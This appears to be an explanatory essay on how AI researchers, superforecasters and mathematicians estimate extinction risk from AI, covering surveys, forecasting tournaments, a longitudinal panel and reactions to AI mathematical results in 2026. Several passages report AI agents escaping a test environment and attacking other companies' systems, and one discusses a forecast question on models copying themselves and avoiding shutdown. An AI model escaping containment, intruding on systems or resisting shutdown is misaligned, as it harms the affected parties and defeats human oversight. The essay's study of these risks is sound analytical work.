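The two results are still hard to reconcile, because the median researcher gives a 5% chance to something like human extinction, yet almost everyone names another worry first. Some of them may expect the danger to be decades away. Others may mean a severe loss of human influence rather than everyone's death. The AI Impacts questions cover both, and Grace admits that they don't show how much probability belongs to each. Or perhaps many people write down 5% and don't think about it further, in which case the number is a weak guide to what they believe.

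In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. In the same survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone could quote the first figure to show that the profession is dismissive, or the second to show that it is frightened.

### Who counts as an expert

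Changing who is surveyed affects the estimates even more than changing the question. In February 2026 a survey of 59 AI safety leaders produced a median risk estimate of 25%, five times the AI Impacts figure. These leaders may know the arguments better than anyone else, but most of them presumably chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so their agreement with each other is unsurprising.

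| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2019 | Probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | Median 2% |
| 327 researchers in computational linguistics | 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| 2,778 authors at six leading AI venues | 2023 | Probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | Median 5% |
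| 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 2024 | The one thing that most worries them | 3% named existential risk |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Their estimate of the risk | Median 25% |

The table's sharp rise in concern between 2024 and 2026 is almost no evidence that researchers changed their minds, because the last row describes a small group of specialists and the others describe the wider field.

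### Does knowing the arguments make researchers more worried?

The safety leaders might be more worried because they know more about AI safety. Field's 2025 survey seems to support this, since the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21% of all the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. This is close to the argument about control that persuades Hinton. Some of the others may know the idea by another name, but many AI experts seem to reject or ignore an argument they have never properly heard.

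The AI Impacts data show a modest association between thought and concern, which depends on the wording of the question. On the direct questions about extinction, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%, according to Grace and colleagues. On the general question, their median was 5%, the same as for respondents who had thought little about the subject and for the whole sample.

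One table in the preprint seems to show a much stronger effect. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% can't be right, because it would put the group's median above 10%, and another table gives that median as 5% for the same question.

If thinking about the arguments caused the entire difference between 5% and 9%, the Bayesian update would correspond to a likelihood ratio of slightly less than two. Reading the safety literature would then make most researchers only mildly more concerned, and it would not move a typical researcher from the field's median to Hinton's 10% to 20%.

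We don't know that thinking more about AI risk caused the difference, since worried people may think about the subject more, as Grace and her co-authors point out. There is also a less obvious kind of selection. A researcher who finds the argument silly and goes back to work on image recognition will say they have given it little thought, while one who finds it troubling will keep reading. After a few years, the people who know most will be the most worried, even if the argument persuades only a minority of those who hear it.

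The two surveys also measure different things. Field asked about knowledge of particular concepts, while AI Impacts asked people to judge how much they had thought about the subject. Someone can think about AI for years without learning what safety researchers have written, and LeCun knows the argument well and still rejects it. A better test would give the arguments to a random selection of researchers and, some months later, compare their answers with those of researchers who hadn't received them.

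### What is known since 2023

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they had apparently not come out by early December 2026. The report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys appeared in a journal in October 2025, so its figures can look two years newer than they are.

The 2023 survey's forecasts about mathematics already look out of date. Respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. Three years later, in November 2026, a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, as Imperatrice reported. A person was involved, so this isn't exactly the event in the question, but it suggests that the field badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.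 The published AI Impacts figures don't show whether researchers responded as they did in 2023, by bringing their dates forward and leaving their estimates of the danger alone, or became much more frightened.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The difference between the two surveys may not mean that a large part of the field has changed its mind.

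But the original survey behind the November figure could not be found, and without its sample, response rate and exact wording, we can learn very little from the comparison. A majority in favour of slowing down would be unsurprising among people at an AI safety workshop, but in a random sample of conference authors, most of whom replied, it would be a much bigger shift than anything AI Impacts recorded between 2016 and 2023. Even then, researchers might want slower progress because they are worried about jobs or misinformation, without having changed their minds about extinction.

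## Forecasters and AI experts who debated the risk with each other

The best way to find out whether argument changes minds is to record people's estimates before and after they hear it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, has come closest to doing this for AI risk. In 2022 and 2023 it ran two projects in which experts and superforecasters debated the risk for weeks or months, and their estimates hardly moved. In the 2023 project, the median estimate of the people worried about AI fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Since 2025 FRI has also run a panel that could eventually show how risk estimates respond to events.

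### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good estimates that both groups could accept.

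Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for being right, which doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to collect the prize for predicting it. People would earn the most by saying it won't happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even for lesser disasters, forecasters get "slow accuracy feedback". For long-run questions, the organisers therefore asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

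In a separate randomised experiment, this method, called reciprocal scoring, produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring. But it rewards people for knowing what others think, so a participant who found a new and correct argument about extinction would earn nothing for being right unless the others came to agree.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially moved either side towards the other.

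Some of the gap came from disagreement about when very capable AI would arrive. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume human-level or transformative AI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from about 0.2% to 1%. That was still a third of what the AI experts gave without that assumption, so the two groups also disagreed about how dangerous such AI would be.

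The debate was patchy. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions and that most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction and needed more time to absorb them. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts don't reflect the events that alarmed Hinton and Bengio.

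### Which side was right about AI progress?

By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What happened | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
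|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each of these four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Because the same rapid improvement in AI caused all four, it is safer to count them as one large surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps three to one. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

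This is a good reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction. Experts also expected fast progress in green technology, and they were wrong. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Many of these experts were probably not the ones who forecast AI progress, but specialists may tend to expect rapid change in their own subject, and the AI specialists may just have happened to be right.

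Across all the questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so deferring to the more accurate forecasters can't yet settle the dispute. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

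### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The tournament may have failed to produce agreement because people had barely engaged with each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether a smaller and more intensive debate would do better, bringing together 22 people in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. FRI published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

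The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They found these participants partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

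The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organisations such as Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for events that might change either person's mind.

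The forecasters and experts were estimating a narrower risk than the loss of control that Bengio and others fear. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction by 2100, or a collapse that kept the human population below a million or the economy tiny for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled billions of people would not count.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Only one of the six clearly cited something a debate might have taught them, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI, one now gave more weight to an AI takeover that fell short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo. The sceptics' median rose but their mean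 fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, which is weak evidence that they moved towards the concerned group.

GPT-4 had just shocked Bengio, but it did not make anyone in the concerned group more worried on balance. Its members already expected rapid progress, but some were surprised that society had begun to react. One participant lowered their estimate of the risk from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern had culminated in a statement by most of the leading figures, presumably the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio had signed.

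### How to measure what would change someone's mind

The participants mainly looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 whose outcome would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each. They also spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

A good crux must matter to the person's view and have a reasonable chance of going either way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if that happens she will raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7% if that doesn't happen, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% comes to 20%. Her estimate will rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, so on average she expects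 it to move by about 5.6 points.

The organisers scored cruxes in logarithms rather than percentage points because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If an outcome moves someone from probability p to probability q, it scores q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). A crux's value is the average score of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux has a value of about 0.0045, which is about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

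A crux can also narrow or widen the gap between two people. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. (All names are aliases.) Their crux was whether evaluators such as METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Blake would stay at roughly 0.2% either way. Yael would go up to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities, which would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and down to 19.4% if they didn't, which would narrow it to 19.2.

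The organisers combined the pair's forecasts of this event into a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points, only about one point less than at the start. Using a logarithmic scale, Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the disagreement would shrink by about 5%. Of the cruxes they found, this one had the largest expected effect in bringing a typical pair together. Most of that effect would come from concerned people becoming less worried if the danger failed to appear.

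### The events that mattered to each side

The median answers for six of the events show how little the two groups' cruxes overlapped.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens | If it doesn't | Sceptics' estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
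| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| At least two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Evidence of AI escaping human control would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold. But sceptics saw only a 1% chance of such evidence appearing, so it added little to how much they expected their estimates to change.

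The most valuable crux for the concerned group was whether respected alignment researchers became less worried, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters became more worried. Both sides would change their minds if people like themselves did. This could be social influence, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a shift as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. People without time to read every safety paper can reasonably rely on those whose judgement they trust. If alignment researchers became less worried, the median sceptic's estimate would not change, but the concerned group's would fall, which would narrow the gap. However, both groups thought this unlikely, and if it doesn't happen the concerned group's estimate will rise, so on average learning the answer should widen the gap between a typical concerned participant and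 a typical sceptic.

Since participants answered the questions about mathematics, AI has clearly solved new mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They expected such an event to barely change the median sceptic's view and to make the concerned group slightly less worried, if anything. These were ten-minute guesses about a hypothetical event, and people may be poor at predicting how they will react to a real one. But the guesses do fit the distinction between AI's arrival and its danger.

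No single event before 2030 explained much of the disagreement. Each participant's own best crux typically had about 5% of the value of a perfect answer for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics. The organisers didn't ask about combinations of events, which might explain considerably more.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives a rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives: 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

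Much of that difference is about how fast AI would gain power. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. Many of the sceptics described themselves as concerned about the risks from advanced AI, and one said they would consider a 1% risk high.

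The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median forecast was still 1%, compared with 32% for the other group.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement partly to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps and no real examples. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents, and they were more willing to follow a theoretical argument to its conclusion. No forecast for 2030 could easily settle which starting point is better. But "worldview" is also a convenient name for whatever other explanations don't cover, and the study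 didn't measure how much of the disagreement it accounts for.

### A panel that asks the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched publicly in November 2025, is a three-year survey that puts new questions to the same groups of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of that wave's 277 experts were computer scientists. Another 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

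In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and another for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers.

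| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts evidently think that AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner. If we ignore the possibilities between slow and rapid progress, someone with these views who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk by 2100 at 3.6%. If, after seeing new models, they think rapid progress is 60% likely, they should raise that to 6.8%. A demonstration of AI's abilities could therefore nearly double their estimate without any new argument about control.

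The 10% does not show a fall from the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, because different people gave it and it assumes rapid progress. Superforecasters do consider some kinds of AI harm likely. In Wave 9, they gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from the panel's initial wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) introduces Wave 8, which covered timelines, technical progress and AI's overall effect on society. The catastrophe forecasts came in Wave 9, with no earlier answers from the same people for comparison. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which was about possible benefits such as longer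 lives and greater wealth. These three waves do not show whether panellists' estimates of catastrophic risk have changed in response to events.

Wave 9 closed just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If FRI repeats the Wave 9 questions, it can check whether the experts who were most surprised by the proof also became more worried about catastrophe. That would be better evidence than anyone's later account of why they changed their mind.

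The panel has its own problem with questions that have no objective answer. FRI first reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. FRI corrected the wording after a reader noticed the error, as recorded in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

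### Were the sceptics stubborn?

There is a plausible argument that at least one group in the 2023 project was unreasonable. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they start from the same prior beliefs and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge between them. The sceptics knew that eleven thoughtful people put the risk at around 25%. A sceptic at 0.1% who gave that view even a 5% weight in a simple average would have moved to about 1.3%. The sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% implies a weight of less than one in a thousand, which seems remarkably confident for a forecast about the next 77 years.

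Karger and colleagues suspect that participants in the 2022 tournament looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody would embarrass them by checking their long-run forecasts. Participants who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's estimates of the risk. This is some evidence that people worried about AI risk are biased, though people who are less worried probably are too.

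The defence of the sceptics is that an argument should move people only if it tells them something new. They had spent the summer of 2022 discussing the subject, and a familiar argument provides almost no new evidence, however well somebody presents it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to become worried. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that the debate would push their estimate above 1%, it should already have been higher than 0.1%. Most open-minded people who start that low should therefore end up low too.

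Aumann's theorem doesn't prove that anyone was irrational either, because it assumes that people start from the same prior beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that this is doubtful in real disagreements. The two groups plainly had different priors if one began with slow historical change and the other with the fate of large mammals.

Misunderstanding also seems unlikely to be the main cause. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists closely matched the other side's own lists. But people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and a few participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

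Ignoring the other side's arguments is easier to defend than ignoring the people who made them. The sceptics may have had good reasons to reject every step of the case for catastrophe, but they had no record of accurate century-long forecasts to justify giving their opponents' judgement almost no weight. The same applies to concerned participants who dismissed the sceptics, although the concerned group did lower its forecasts a little.

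Neither project shows that argument rarely changes minds. FRI chose the 2023 sceptics from people who had stayed below 1% after months of debate, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. The concerned participants included people who worked on AI safety for a living. Most AI researchers haven't spent months debating the risk and don't work on AI safety. Field's survey suggests that many of them don't know one of the main arguments for concern, and they might react quite differently on hearing it for the first time.

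All the participants were also volunteers with time for long debates, and the two groups had different social circles. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. FRI paid the 2023 participants by the hour, so their pay didn't depend on whether they changed their minds or were right about extinction.

Their answers suggest one way a whole group could keep its view for too long. If each sceptic is waiting for other superforecasters to become worried, and each safety researcher is waiting for other safety researchers to become less worried, evidence that would persuade any of them individually might produce no visible change until someone changes position without waiting for the others.

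## Mathematicians and AI company staff in the autumn of 2026

Between July and October 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and several hundred mathematicians signed letters about how fast AI was developing, and several prominent researchers sounded more alarmed than before. The Forecasting Research Institute had recorded its debaters' estimates before and after they heard each other's arguments, but nobody did that here. We therefore have to compare what people said that autumn with what they had published earlier, and track the order of events.

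### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Fable disproves the Jacobian conjecture |
| 24 July | Terence Tao lectures on AI to the International Congress of Mathematicians |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development |
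| 1 August | OpenAI announces results on ten more mathematical problems |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof; Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agrees with Coxon |
| 10 September | The press reports Paul Christiano's warning |
| 11 September | 25 Fields medallists protest about harm to mathematics |
| 15 September | Scott Aaronson writes that he was wrong about AI |
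| 16 September | 42 mathematicians write to the president of the Royal Society |
| 16 October | Timothy Gowers describes his own change of mind |

Three years earlier, leading AI models had struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and one Princeton mathematician called it arguably the best known problem in its branch of geometry. Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the equation that disproved the Jacobian conjecture was short enough to fit in a tweet. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists OpenAI's August results, which range from sphere packing in high dimensions to a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

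The Navier–Stokes problem was much more important. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether their solutions can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where speeds become infinite, if a smooth outside force acts on it.

In June, mathematicians were still complaining that AI companies exaggerated. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, warned that developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). That summer, AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

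Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He did not say that the companies' safety work was fake. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. His post had 104 million views within about a day, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* dates it to Wednesday 9 September, but most reports say Tuesday the 8th.)

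### A proof and a resignation on the same day

The Navier–Stokes proof was a capability demonstration, and Coxon's resignation was a social shock because it showed that someone inside the industry was frightened. Anyone who signed a letter on 16 September had had eight days to think about both, so their signature can't show which of the two moved them.

The summer offers a partial comparison, because AI solved one famous problem after another between May and August while nobody inside a company gave a comparable warning about extinction. Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, responded in his July lecture by describing "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that the experience of mathematicians might be an early warning for other professions. Both were talking about what would happen to people's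 work. The letter about humanity and civilisation came only after Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano had spoken.

This suggests that the mathematical results by themselves mostly made mathematicians worry about mathematics, and that the warnings from AI researchers drew their attention to larger dangers. But the comparison is weak, because solving a Millennium Prize problem was a greater shock than any of the summer's results and might have produced the same letter even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

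The two events may also have reinforced each other. People who think superhuman AI is many decades away can easily dismiss a frightened employee, but this is harder in the week when AI has solved a problem they thought would outlast them. If the proof alone would have alarmed 5 mathematicians in 100 and the resignation alone another 5, but the two together alarmed 30, then 20 of the 30 needed both, and their change of mind can't be attributed to either event alone.

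### Scott Aaronson's change of mind

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist in Texas, is the clearest example that autumn of a researcher who changed his mind. In 2008 he titled a blog post "The Singularity Is Far". In March 2023, in "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?", he gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. But in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the Singularity, the point at which AI's growth transforms civilisation beyond recognition, "has already started". He adds that he was wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, was right.

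He bases his argument on what he recalls sceptics saying twenty years ago. They expected many warning signs before a machine could take over the world. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites together, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize Problems. That, they said, would be the time to panic. Both have now happened, so he thinks anyone who accepted this test in 2006 should admit that it has been met. He has no patience with people who respond to each new result by naming something else AI can't do yet.

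It is good practice to decide in advance what would change your mind. However, Aaronson wrote this list from memory in September 2026, and the signs on it are the ones that had just appeared. A list from 2006 would probably have included some that hadn't, such as a robot that can do the housework. (He mentions that he still unloads the dishwasher.)

It is also unclear how much his estimate of the danger has risen. To state his current position, he types more than a hundred capital As instead of giving a probability. He says there is no longer any real uncertainty that the rest of our lives will mostly revolve around AI, but still enormous uncertainty about what those lives will be like. Someone equally astonished by the mathematics could still put the risk of extinction at 2%. But he was also struck by the escaped agents, so his estimate of the danger has probably risen too.

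Argument alone probably does not explain his change of mind. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, so he had known the arguments, and many of the people who believe them, for years without being terrified. He gives the demonstrations, which were new, as his reason.

### Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers

Tao is a harder case, because his earlier published views were mostly about what AI could do for mathematics. In 2023 he predicted that AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research by 2026 if people used it properly. So he had expected rapid progress, but an AI that helps write a paper is much less disturbing than one that solves famous problems by itself. Howlett describes Tao's July lecture as more foreboding than any of Tao's previous comments on the subject. In September Tao signed the Fields medallists' protest and supported the letter to the Royal Society.

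His tone had clearly changed, but he doesn't seem to have published a probability of extinction before or after the summer. He could have thought for years that the risk was serious and seen no reason for a mathematician to talk about it. He became more willing to support a public warning, but we can't tell whether his estimate of the risk went up.

There is a better record of how Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, changed his mind. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers thinks this was probably because he didn't take extinction nearly as seriously as Yudkowsky did and could offer only a beginner's objections. At the time he was more anxious about climate change than about AI.

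In early September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided it was time to think harder about the question. Around the start of October he sat next to Jessica Wang, a mathematician who had moved towards AI safety, at a conference dinner, and she gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He had been avoiding the book, but he read it within 24 hours and found it better than expected.

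Almost every step in his change of mind involved another person, but his colleagues mainly got him to read the arguments, which he then judged for himself. He also remained very uncertain, which we would not expect from someone who was just adopting his friends' opinion. This kind of social influence is more respectable than copying, but it still depends partly on chance, such as which book a neighbour at dinner is carrying.

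Tsimerman was already concerned about AI risk before that autumn, and his paper with Andrew Critch on extinction scenarios dates from 2025. When he received a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, at that summer's congress, he surprised many people by immediately announcing that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reports that he gave two reasons: he was very worried about AI, and he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Progress in AI may have affected his career mainly by making mathematical research less attractive.

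### Did the mathematicians see the danger for themselves?

The letter of 16 September was from 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it meant for humanity and civilisation. They wanted the Society to declare an emergency. *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026) opened the letter to other mathematicians, and the number of signatories had reached almost 200 by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). About 500 other mathematicians had endorsed it by November, as Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

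Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, introduced the letter in a guest post on Tao's blog. Green (2026) writes in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development should worry us. He is answering the common question of whether warnings about AI are just hype from the companies.

Mathematicians are unusually good judges of what AI has achieved in their own subject. They know how hard the problems were and how many able people had failed to solve them. They don't have to take a company's word that a proof is correct, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. In the letter they say that within three months the leading models went "from around the level of a strong student" to solving open research questions, a claim that few other professions could have tested for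 themselves.

AI companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce, so outsiders hear about the successes and may never learn how many attempts failed. Aaronson reports that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, and he describes a complicated dispute over how people and machines contributed to the result. Mathematicians could see that the problem had been solved, but not how much of the work AI had done unaided.

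The first 42 signatories had also been exposed to other people's warnings. Luckhurst says the letter came after AI executives had said there was a 10% chance of human extinction in the next decade. Kovalenko's *Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the letter and the news report about it, mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had given similar warnings. The letter was written eight days after Coxon's resignation, so it can't show that all 42 became worried by studying the proofs in August, though they may have. People who signed later had seen 42 eminent names on the letter, so some of them may have been following the first signatories.

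### Leaving out people with industry ties

*Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states at the start, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." The signatories applied this rule strictly enough to exclude Tao, who supported the letter and is a Fellow but has collaborated with the industry.

The rule is a good answer to the suspicion that the signatories were promoting somebody's product, but it also excludes some of the people who know the systems best. A mathematician who has worked with OpenAI for a year may know much better where its models fail than one who has only read the announcements. We can't tell whether the rule made the group look more worried or less, since nobody published the views of the ineligible mathematicians.

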